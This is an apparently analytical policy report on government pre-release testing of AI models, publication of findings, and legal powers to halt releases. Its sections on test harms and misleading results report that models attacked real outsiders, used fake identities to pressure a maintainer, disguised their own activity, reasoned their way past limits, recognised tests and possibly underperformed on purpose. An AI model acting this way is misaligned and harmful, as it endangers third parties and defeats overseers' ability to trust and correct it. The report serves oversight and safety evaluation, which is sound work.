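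CAISI's April 2026 evaluation of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was broader, using nine benchmarks that, according to NIST, covered hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI estimated that the model was about eight months behind the leading American ones. UK AISI looked only at hacking and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Both estimates can be right because they cover different skills. An official working out how long hospitals have before anyone can download a model like Heron should use the hacking estimate.

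State testers also test safeguards without testing a whole model. In October 2026 UK AISI examined the practice of leaving dangerous material out of the training data for open-weight protein models. This effectively removed the right abilities, but fine-tuning might restore them, which is a serious weakness in an open-weight model.

### When a test harms outsiders

To test whether a model can hack, testers have to give it a target and the tools to attack it. In July 2026 UK AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an older one, using seven models in 122 runs. It had switched off the developers' cyber filters and allowed internet access, partly so that the models could download tools. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes ten of those runs in which models acted against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its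 35.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project unrelated to the exercise. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who approves changes. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but conceded that in several cases the outcome had depended on human vigilance because there was no technical barrier as a backup.

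The behaviour began on 25 July. Staff had no monitoring designed to watch the test itself, and nobody noticed until the 28th, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had made the exercise look impossible to solve within its limits. But Mythos 5 also broke the limits in runs with correct instructions, so fixing the mistake wouldn't have been enough to prevent the behaviour.

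In October the institute published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first tested whether Mythos 5 had mistaken the maintainer for a character in the exercise. They restarted the attack in a simulation, working from a summary of what the model had done so far, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

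Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was fictional. For example, it treated the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as proof that the testers had planted it, though plenty of real programmers keep such files. The bad reasons always supported carrying on, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable models did. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect it arose because training rewarded the model for finishing tasks. They acknowledge that their evidence for this is indirect, because they don't know the details of the training.

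To find out whether other models would do the same, the researchers built 100 simulated hacking exercises, each starting after several failed attempts. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
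| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The July attack was therefore not a freak event, although these rates come from hard hacking exercises and don't apply to ordinary use.

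UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most testing could resume around the start of October, after three changes made with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. The institute tightened its control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and redesigned the tests and their environments. It had committed to requiring staff to justify internet access each time, and to assuming that a capable model may try to go beyond its task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests.

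An internet block can fail, as it did in the four earlier incidents that Anthropic disclosed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts that missed one of the four, which dated from January and came to light only in August. Before each set of runs, testers should try to reach an outside website from the test machine and cancel the test if they succeed.

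Australian government guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's own safeguards to contain the model. The guidance recommends using passwords and keys that expire quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown.

Isolation makes a cyber test less realistic, because real attackers use the internet. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reported that AI laboratories and security firms were reconsidering their methods in August. Heron's testers can recover most of the realism by storing copies of the hacking tools and public software that Heron might try to download. Heron may have to run on its developer's servers, but the machine that carries out its commands doesn't need internet access. If a test does require it, a senior official should approve the access in writing,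 and someone with the power to stop the run should watch it live.

### How much a clean result proves

Claude Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in 300 runs. The true rate could still be about 1%. If a model fails in a share *p* of runs, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1% and *n* at 300, that chance is about 5%, so testers using the usual 95% standard can't rule out 1%. There is a handy approximation:

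*highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of clean runs*

A 1% rate would mean up to 100,000 failures in 10 million uses. The testers would need 300,000 clean runs to bring that limit down to 100 failures. Mythos 5.1 failed once in 300 runs, which by the same formula raises the limit only to about 1.6%, so little separates it from Opus 5.5.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. The 300 runs came from 100 exercises repeated three times each. If a model always did the same thing in the same exercise, the testers would have only 100 separate results, and the limit would be 3%. Runs can also affect each other. In the July incident, one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Few customers will give Opus 5.5 a hacking exercise after several failed attempts, so the 100,000 figure applies only to 10 million uses like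 those in the test.

In its guidance on the statistics of AI evaluations, NIST argues that testers should state which statistical model they use to analyse results. For a test like this one, that would mean saying whether they count 300 results or 100.

Testing whether Heron helps beginners requires people. The testers could randomly split untrained volunteers into two groups, let only one group use Heron, and compare how many in each complete a harmless version of the task. Suppose 20% would succeed without Heron and 30% with it. The number of people needed in each group is:

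*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.20 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.70] ÷ (0.30 − 0.20)² ≈ 290*

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the trial's power, its chance of detecting the rise if it is real, at 80%. A trial needs far more people to detect a smaller effect.

| Success without Heron | Success with Heron | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | About 1,090 |
| 20% | 30% | About 290 |
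| 20% | 40% | About 80 |

A trial with only 50 people in each group would miss a rise from 20% to 30% nearly four times out of five. The testers might accurately report "no significant difference", and a minister might wrongly conclude that Heron doesn't help beginners. Before recruiting anyone, the testers should decide on the smallest rise that officials would act on and make the trial large enough to detect it reliably.

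Recruiting and vetting 580 volunteers in 30 days while keeping an unreleased model secret would be very hard. The testers could run the large trial on the developer's previous model, which is already public, and then use automated tests to estimate how much more Heron can do. They could also count the steps each volunteer completes instead of recording only a pass or fail. This usually requires fewer volunteers, though completing more steps doesn't always mean getting closer to causing harm.

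### Why a good result can still mislead

Even a large test can be falsely reassuring. GPT-5.5 never attacked in 500 runs, but its reasoning suggests that it mostly stopped because of practical obstacles. A more capable model might get past them, and OpenAI's later models did attack more often (7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra). Testers could not have foreseen this from GPT-5.5's score alone, so they should also record why a model stopped and repeat some runs with the obstacles removed.

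Weak elicitation causes the same problem in capability tests. If Heron's testers had stopped at 10 million tokens, they would have reported that it couldn't get into the hospital at all. Testers can guard against this by plotting success against computing budget and stating whether the curve was still rising when they stopped. They can also ask a second team to spend a few days trying to beat the first team's score. Where the access agreement allows it, fine-tuning helps expose a model that is deliberately underperforming.

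A model may also behave well because it recognises the test. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because it judged the attack out of scope or harmful, which is a better reason than GPT-5.5's. But Anthropic's newer models considered that they might be in a test of their behaviour much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of the test. UK AISI had the same difficulty in the spring. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 made no unprompted attempt to sabotage safety research, but every model the institute tested could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when asked to.

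Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked partly because it thought nobody could get hurt. The attacks still matter, because the July incident happened when a model wrongly treated real people as part of a simulation, and OpenAI has found models reasoning that they are in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model describes its surroundings as fake.

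Testers can make a model less likely to recognize a test by removing clues. In April 2026 UK AISI put an AI agent in one of its own isolated test environments, and despite initial countermeasures the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it. Testers can also build scenarios from records of real use, and ask the model after each run what it thought the run was for. They should publish the main result alongside the share of runs in which the model suspected a test. None of this proves that a model would behave the same way outside a test, and models are getting better at noticing when they are being tested.

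Leaked tasks inflate scores, because a model trained on the answers can repeat them. This can raise a false alarm about a dangerous ability, or make a model's safeguards or behaviour look better than they are. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro using two tests with unpublished questions, including one it had written itself. ExploitBench is public and uses flaws found since 2023, so the training data of a model trained in 2026 could include some of them. Testers can keep part of every test secret and compare scores on the secret and public parts. If a model does much better on the public part, it was probably trained on the answers.

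A good result can go out of date when the developer updates the product or computing gets cheaper. A criminal who could afford 10 million tokens in June may be able to afford 100 million a year later. The testers should therefore give each finding an expiry date, perhaps six months after the test, and save the tasks, settings and scoring rules so that another team can repeat the test under the same conditions.

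## Deciding what to publish

Heron's testers think the model could let a moderately skilled criminal attack a hospital. Because officials can't refuse approval, much of the pressure on Heron's developer to delay the launch has to come from people who know the result. A hospital group might refuse to buy from the company, an insurer might raise the company's premiums, or a legislator might ask why the launch is going ahead. They can't do this if only the developer and a few officials have read the report.

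Publication also lets outsiders check the testers. If an official asks a company to delay a model, published findings help outsiders judge whether the danger justified the request.

### Reasons for secrecy

A report can help attackers even if it leaves out the method. If testers announce that Heron can break into a particular hospital records system, criminals learn that the system has a weakness, and some may find it with other tools. Secrecy is most useful before the records system's maker fixes the flaw. It becomes less useful once Heron is on sale, because anyone with an account can try the same attack.

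Publishing test questions spoils them, but testers can describe a test without giving it away. In their July 2026 report on Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI gave the number of steps, machines and subnetworks in their simulated company network, but not the steps themselves.

Technical details can expose trade secrets, such as how a developer's filters work. The developer can point out such details before publication, and testers can usually remove them without changing the conclusion.

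Results can also move share prices. Google's parent company is listed on the stock market, and anyone who heard early that its new model had done badly could sell shares before the price fell. This risk is a good reason to limit who knows beforehand and to publish to everyone at once, outside trading hours. It doesn't justify withholding results altogether, because insiders have longer to trade on a result that stays secret for months.

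### The halt to CAISI's publications

The American testers used to publish some of their work, including reports with their British counterparts on the two American models they tested jointly in late 2024. After the American body was renamed CAISI in 2025, its best-known reports were about Chinese models. For example, it found that Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model at the time but still behind the leading American ones. CAISI published only a few of its more than 40 evaluations.

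On 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the story and described a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much the public sees.

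Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on competitive grounds. In a letter of 26 June to the national cyber director and the president's science adviser, Budd (2026) argued that published findings help American researchers build better models and tests, and that CAISI's work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He supported the NSA's role in testing and asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

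Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, was more concerned that the public wasn't learning about Chinese propaganda. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told CAISI to study whether Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points and, as appropriate, to publish the results. In the August letter from Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, Khanna complained that CAISI's latest evaluations had left this out. He also asked the Commerce Department to explain reports that CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements and that officials had blocked its assessments. The omission of propaganda may predate the halt, because CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May, already concentrated on technical skills.

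Both letters contain much more information about Chinese models than about American ones. But the best American models got much further through the simulated company network than Kimi K3, so a warning about them could matter more.

The Kimi K3 report came out six weeks after the reported order to stop, so the halt wasn't total. It compared the Chinese model with "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promptly cited it as evidence that the United States was ahead. If a government publishes its rivals' weaknesses but not its own companies' results, even a fair test can look like propaganda.

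Britain had already published scores for some American models by name. According to the Korean news site Digital Today, UK AISI reported in spring 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had succeeded on 71.4% of the institute's hardest hacking challenges, and Anthropic's Mythos on 68.6%. GPT-5.5 also completed the simulated company attack in two of ten attempts, though no model got through a separate simulation of an industrial control system. People running factories and office networks can learn about their different risks from these separate results, but not from a pooled American average.

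CAISI doesn't appear to have resumed regular publication. On 8 November, ABC News carried an Associated Press report that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. The Kimi K3 report, last updated on 12 August, seems to be the only model evaluation it released between the halt and early December.

### The unpublished framework

The White House would not disclose the contents of the voluntary testing framework it finished in August, or say when companies would start using it, Constantin reported. Officials went through the framework with AI companies on 4 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that there were no plans to make it public. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

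Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, written for the group, Allen (2026) argued that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products and which customers got access, without oversight from Congress. Allen also pointed out that the administration had retaliated against an AI company before, so the public had little reason to assume it was acting in good faith.

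The lawsuit first produced 132 pages of records, but these revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it was withholding all 30 remaining records, a total of 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's list:

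- The framework itself is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Officials cited national security, a cybersecurity law, and the confidentiality of internal advice.
- Another seven-page document is a draft executive order from May, which the government identified as the record on the framework's legal authority.
- The other 28 records are emails and one letter telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. Officials said the names came from confidential customer lists.

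The last group shows that officials were clearing customers for early access, which gives Allen's argument some support. But the companies seem to have supplied the lists, so officials may have been vetting customers more than choosing them.

The national security claim is harder to assess. That exemption covers classified information, yet Constantin reported in August that the framework was unclassified and only its benchmarks and thresholds were secret. Perhaps the seven pages include some thresholds, or somebody classified the document later. Officials could normally black out any thresholds and release the rest, but they claim in their letter that no part can be separated. A court may have to decide whether that is true.

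The White House had apparently not published the framework by early December. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) notes that outsiders still don't know which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments. Conner calls the system "de facto" licensing, as does the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Publishing the text might help settle whether that label is accurate. A clear date after which a company could release its model without the government's agreement would count against the label, at least on paper.

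### Rules, tests, findings and details

Officials can decide separately whether to publish the rules, the fact that a test took place, the overall finding and the technical detail.

| Information | Who needs it | Main reason to withhold it | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, including who decides and by when | All developers, legislators and courts | A developer could train a model to score just below a known threshold | Publish before testing starts, but keep test questions and sensitive thresholds secret |
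| Fact of the test | Customers, rival developers and other governments | It could reveal an unannounced product | Publish on release day |
| Overall finding | Customers, insurers, legislators and people at risk | It could point attackers towards a weak target | Publish on release day, without naming the target if it is still vulnerable |
| Technical detail | The developer and whoever must fix the flaw, then researchers | It could help attackers, spoil the test or expose trade secrets | Share it immediately with those who can fix the flaw, and publish a safe version later |

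The case for secrecy is weakest for the rules, which makes the American framework very hard to defend. Small developers need to know how many days officials have to answer a company so that they can plan a launch, and publishing that deadline would not help criminals.

The public often learns about a test from the company. Google said in July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. But a company that skipped the test or did badly has little reason to mention it, so the testing body should keep its own public list.

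When a finding about one model is too sensitive to publish, testers can still report a trend across models. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses two years of test results to show how capabilities are changing. This helps hospitals and legislators prepare, though a customer can't use it to decide whether to buy Heron.

### A disclosure schedule for Heron

In this schedule, the testers first break into the replica hospital on 20 March, while Heron is still in development. The rules were public before the first test.

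| Date | Developer | Other agencies | Legislature | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–27 March | Learns how Heron broke in | The cyber defence agency gets the details and works with the maker of the hospital software | The responsible committee hears in confidence that testers found a serious flaw | Nothing yet |
| 18 May | Receives the draft report | Health officials receive advice on protecting hospitals | Nothing new | Nothing yet |
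| 25 May | Sends its comments | Learn whether the release version differs from the one tested | Nothing new | Nothing yet |
| 29 May | Receives the final report | Receive the final report | Receives the full report, the developer's comments and a classified annex | Nothing yet |
| 1 June | Releases Heron | Watch for attacks | Can question officials and the company | Gets a one-page summary and the developer's reply |
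| 30 August | Can comment on the technical report beforehand | Confirm which flaws remain | Gets a list of anything still secret, with reasons | Gets the technical report without attack instructions |

The software's maker has nearly ten weeks between 27 March and the launch to fix the flaw. If it hasn't finished by 1 June, the public summary can refer to "a common type of hospital software" without naming the product. That may still give attackers a hint, but otherwise the model would go on general sale without any public warning to hospitals and their patients.

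The publication schedule needs to allow for changes to the developer's plans. If the developer launches early, the testers should publish the summary the same day. If it postpones the launch, they can delay publication too, unless people outside the company are already using Heron. If it abandons the model, they can include the result in a yearly report on trends.

UK AISI and CAISI have worked faster than this, publishing their Kimi K3 findings seven days after the model's release and four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. They labelled the findings preliminary, partly because Moonshot's hosting limited which tests they could run. A quick report that states its limits is better than a complete one that arrives after people have downloaded the model. But four days would give hospitals very little time, so they need a private warning before the report is published.

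### A right to comment but not to veto

Heron's developer has a week to correct mistakes and identify secrets in the draft. If it says, for example, that a faulty tool made the model look weaker than it was, the testers should check that claim, and if it points out that a paragraph reveals how to turn off the model's filters, they should remove the detail. They should not delete a figure such as three successful attacks in ten attempts just because the developer thinks it sounds alarming.

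The GAO works similarly. It sends draft reports to the federal agencies it has examined, then usually prints their comments with the final version. This lets the agencies dispute a finding in public without letting them suppress it.

If the developer and the testers disagree about a trade secret, a named official outside the testing team should decide within two days. The legislature's committee should see both versions. If the developer misses the comment deadline, the report should go ahead without its reply, since otherwise a company could block publication by not responding.

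Even with these protections, some companies may avoid a test that could embarrass them. Testers can reduce the risk of unfair treatment by agreeing before the first run to publish every covered model's result in the same form. This won't reassure companies that expect to do badly, and they may decline to take part if the programme is voluntary. But if companies can choose afterwards which results become public, customers will mostly see the good ones.

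### Stopping a test from becoming an advertisement

Heron's developer might put "tested by the government" on its website. The claim would be true, but many customers would hear "the government thinks this is safe". The risk is greatest when officials confirm that a test took place and keep the finding secret, because nobody can check what the company has left out. Publishing the finding makes the slogan much less useful:

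> Government testers examined Heron before release. With its safeguards reduced, it broke into a simulated hospital in 3 of 10 attempts. Two specialists took six days to defeat the safeguards on the release version. The testers did not test whether Heron helps beginners. This summary is not an approval, and it does not cover later versions.

The testing agreement could require the company to link to this summary whenever it mentions the test, and forbid it from using the agency's logo in advertising. If the company quotes only the sentence about the six days, the testers should publicly correct the impression the same day. Some customers will still see only the slogan. Crash-test stars carry a similar risk, but they at least show a car buyer how well the car did, not just that it was tested.

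## Acting on a bad result without a licence

Suppose Heron's developer reads the testers' report and decides to launch on 1 June anyway. Officials can't refuse approval, because the launch doesn't need any. Their options still range from a private conversation to emergency powers. In June 2026 the American government used one of the harshest of these against models it had helped to test.

### From private advice to emergency powers

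Testers need no legal power to advise a developer privately. They show the developer how Heron got into the replica hospital and suggest a fix. This often works, as it did when OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent within a business day, but it relies on the company wanting the fix. Heron's skill at break-ins may come from the same training that makes it good at programming, so a fix could make it worse at programming, and its developer may not want to sell a less capable model.

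A request to delay has no legal force either, so a company may refuse it or obey out of fear. Both happened in June 2026. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* said Anthropic released its new models after the administration had asked it to pause. Two weeks later OpenAI accepted a similar request, having seen what happened to Anthropic. American law puts some limit on threats. In 2024 the Supreme Court held, in a case brought by the National Rifle Association, that officials can't coerce private companies into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. It is unclear how far that protects the release of an AI model.

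Officials can ask the developer to release the model to trusted partners first, which Executive Order 14409 provides for if the developer consents. A few large hospital groups could then start protecting their systems on 18 May, but a small rural hospital probably wouldn't be on the list. Secret lists also invite favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the Democratic one. Nobody has shown that officials have done anything like this, but no published rule would stop them.

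A public warning usually needs no new law, as long as officials protect the company's secrets. It gives every hospital the same notice. But it can't stop the launch, and it will hurt the company unfairly if the test was wrong.

The government can also refuse to buy from the developer under its ordinary procurement powers. This works only on companies that still have government sales to lose. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) recounts that in February 2026 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. Officials had therefore already carried out that threat when they asked the company in June to hold back its new models.

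Liability works through the courts after somebody gets hurt. A hospital could sue Heron's developer for negligence and use the test report as evidence. State law adds some pressure. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. But the hospital would have to prove that Heron caused the harm, and the developer could blame the criminal who used it or the hospital's own weak defences. A start-up might also go bankrupt before it paid for the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit may not deter it much.

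A court order could block the release, but officials would have to persuade a judge that the release would break an existing law. Without a statute on dangerous models, they would need to extend a law written for something else, such as public nuisance law, to cover the release. They might also have to show the judge classified evidence. They would have two weeks, from 18 May to 1 June, to get the order.

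Emergency powers are faster. In the United States they include export controls and, more doubtfully, the Defense Production Act. British ministers can make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 if an emergency is happening or about to happen and existing law isn't enough. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days. But legislators wrote all these powers for floods, wars and arms sales. They don't define a dangerous model or set out a procedure for deciding when it has become safe enough to sell again.

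### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It is built on Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, and has safeguards meant to keep ordinary users from accessing those abilities.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placing both models under export controls. According to Axios, the letter required a licence to export or re-export the models or transfer them within the country, and threatened financial and civil penalties. The controls applied everywhere outside the United States and to every foreign national inside it, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

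Anthropic switched both models off for everybody that night. Blocking foreign internet addresses wouldn't have been enough, because the order also covered a foreign student in Ohio. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to check users' nationality. Anthropic's less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

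The government's public explanation came mostly from an unnamed official, who told Axios that another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos had alarmed the administration. The official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, and thought this could take a few weeks.

Anthropic disputed the danger. It said that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As far as the company could tell, the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. No tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, though Anthropic expected that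 somebody eventually would. The company argued that recalling every model with such a narrow flaw would stop nearly all new releases.

Both accounts may be accurate. Somebody found a jailbreak, and the two sides disagreed about how much it mattered. If officials mainly wanted time to secure government computers, even a narrow jailbreak might have worried them, because it suggested wider ones would follow. But export controls were an odd way to get that time. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a British hospital lost access. And if GPT-5.5 could do the same things, controlling only Anthropic's models protected very little.

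Outside opinion was also divided, as two reactions quoted by Kahn show. Dean Ball, who had co-written the "kick the tires" proposal a month earlier, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, and called it "cartoonish" either way. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising its model as too dangerous to release.

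### The legal questions

The government didn't publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the order was most likely issued under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that act, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department has regularly sent these "is-informed" letters to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China.

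Those letters normally name particular customers, but the one to Anthropic covered every foreign national, a scope that Just Security calls unprecedented. It is also hard to see how a power aimed at weapons of mass destruction applies to a jailbreak that finds software bugs, unless officials had a concern they didn't disclose.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Its customers send questions to the company's computers and get answers back, but the model's weights never leave. In 2009 guidance on cloud computing, the Commerce Department said that selling remote use of computing power wasn't in itself an export. The department could argue that a frontier model is different, but it hasn't done so publicly.

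Anthropic complied and negotiated, and it would have had trouble getting a court to answer these questions. The 2018 act exempts decisions made under it from the usual law on judicial review of federal agencies, so a company mostly has to rely on constitutional claims.

A bipartisan group of House members raised some of the same questions. They wrote to the Commerce Department to ask what standards and "evidentiary thresholds" it had applied and whether it would apply them again, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo. They asked for an answer by 26 June.

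The government partly cleared the models that day, the same day OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6. Anthropic promised officials closer cooperation and put Fable 5 back into service. CAISI's researchers praised the model's safeguards, although CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had just forced the model off the market. By 25 July UK AISI was running Mythos 5 in its cyber tests, so at least one foreign body had access again.

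### Freer, or only less certain?

Because there was no licensing law, Anthropic committed no offence when it released Fable 5 against the administration's wishes. But three days later it lost its best products without a hearing, a published standard or a date for getting them back.

A company might not value this kind of freedom much, because it is unpredictable. In an invented example, a licensing office would delay every model by 30 days, whereas without licences 80% of models launch on time and officials block the other 20% for 60 days. The average delay is then only 12 days, so companies are freer overall. But a developer can't tell a hospital group whether its new model will still be available next week, and a customer that builds its work around the model may prefer a predictable 30-day delay.

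Several critics of the June order wanted more law as a result. Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration in August about what the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner (2026) called its "unpredictable oversight". They argued that a rigorous and predictable process for evaluating frontier models needs a statute (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026). Just Security looked at the government's options and reached a similar conclusion, that the Commerce Department may have only private, one-off orders to use unless the administration is willing to consider broader safety rules.

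The Center for American Progress goes further and calls the American system "voluntary" in name only, because Anthropic's punishment serves as a threat to everybody else. It cites Axios, which described the government as giving OpenAI "the green light" for GPT-5.6 on 8 July. The argument is persuasive about the companies involved that month, but two cases are a small sample. The claim is literally true in one respect, because Lutnick's letter did impose a licence requirement. It covered only foreign access, but Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from the rest, so the requirement affected all users.

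A licence wouldn't have guaranteed Anthropic a better outcome. An administration hostile to the company could have delayed its application, and Fable 5 might never have launched. Companies get certainty from published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal, which a government can include in or omit from either a licensing law or a stop power.

### What the companies propose

OpenAI has proposed a government evaluator that can't block a release. If Heron's developer ignored its findings, officials could use only the milder responses and any emergency powers they already had. Testing would be voluntary if companies could decline to take part, and otherwise compulsory with a non-binding result.

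Anthropic wants the government to be able to stop a dangerous model. Its Advanced AI Framework, which it has promoted since June 2026, takes aviation as its example. American regulators must certify a new airliner's design before it carries passengers, and they can ground the aircraft later, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in the autumn does not require a licence of this kind, and its power to stop a model is much weaker than the power to ground an aircraft.

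Politico obtained the draft and published it on 16 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. Private evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess the companies and their models. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber-attack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it.

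The Commerce Department would then have to ask a federal court for an order. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale.

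Heron might well launch despite this process. Breaking into one poorly defended hospital probably wouldn't injure 50 people, so the department would have to show that one attack could hit many hospitals using the same software. If the evaluators finished on 18 May and took the full 72 hours to report, officials would have 11 days to prepare and win a case before launch.

Hashim argues that the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now, because it would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks. The draft would also never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the wording on state law was "not precise enough". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*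 that the company promised to revise it.

Anthropic understandably wants a judge involved, since it had lost two models to an unexplained letter four months earlier. A judge who owes officials no deference is good protection against a vindictive government, but slow and uncertain protection against a dangerous model. Congress could get most of both protections by letting officials impose a short halt immediately and requiring them to justify it in court within days.

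### The bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act comes close to that compromise. Under an early House draft, a state or federal attorney general would ask a judge to block deployment, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner. The bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July gave that power to the commerce secretary instead.

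Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out how the July version would work:

1. The largest developers hire an independent verification organisation, a private evaluator that the government has licensed.
2. If the evaluator decides that a model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.
3. The secretary can issue a provisional order restricting the model's development, release or internal use. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. The order expires after 45 days.
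4. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days. The secretary can renew it only by making a fresh finding.
5. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to federal court. Congress receives a copy of every order.

Breaking an order could cost a developer up to $10 million per violation per day, and deliberate violations would be a crime. The two orders together could last 135 days before the secretary needed a new finding. At the rate METR measured in November, AI time horizons would more than double in that time, so a company could lose its lead even under a temporary order.

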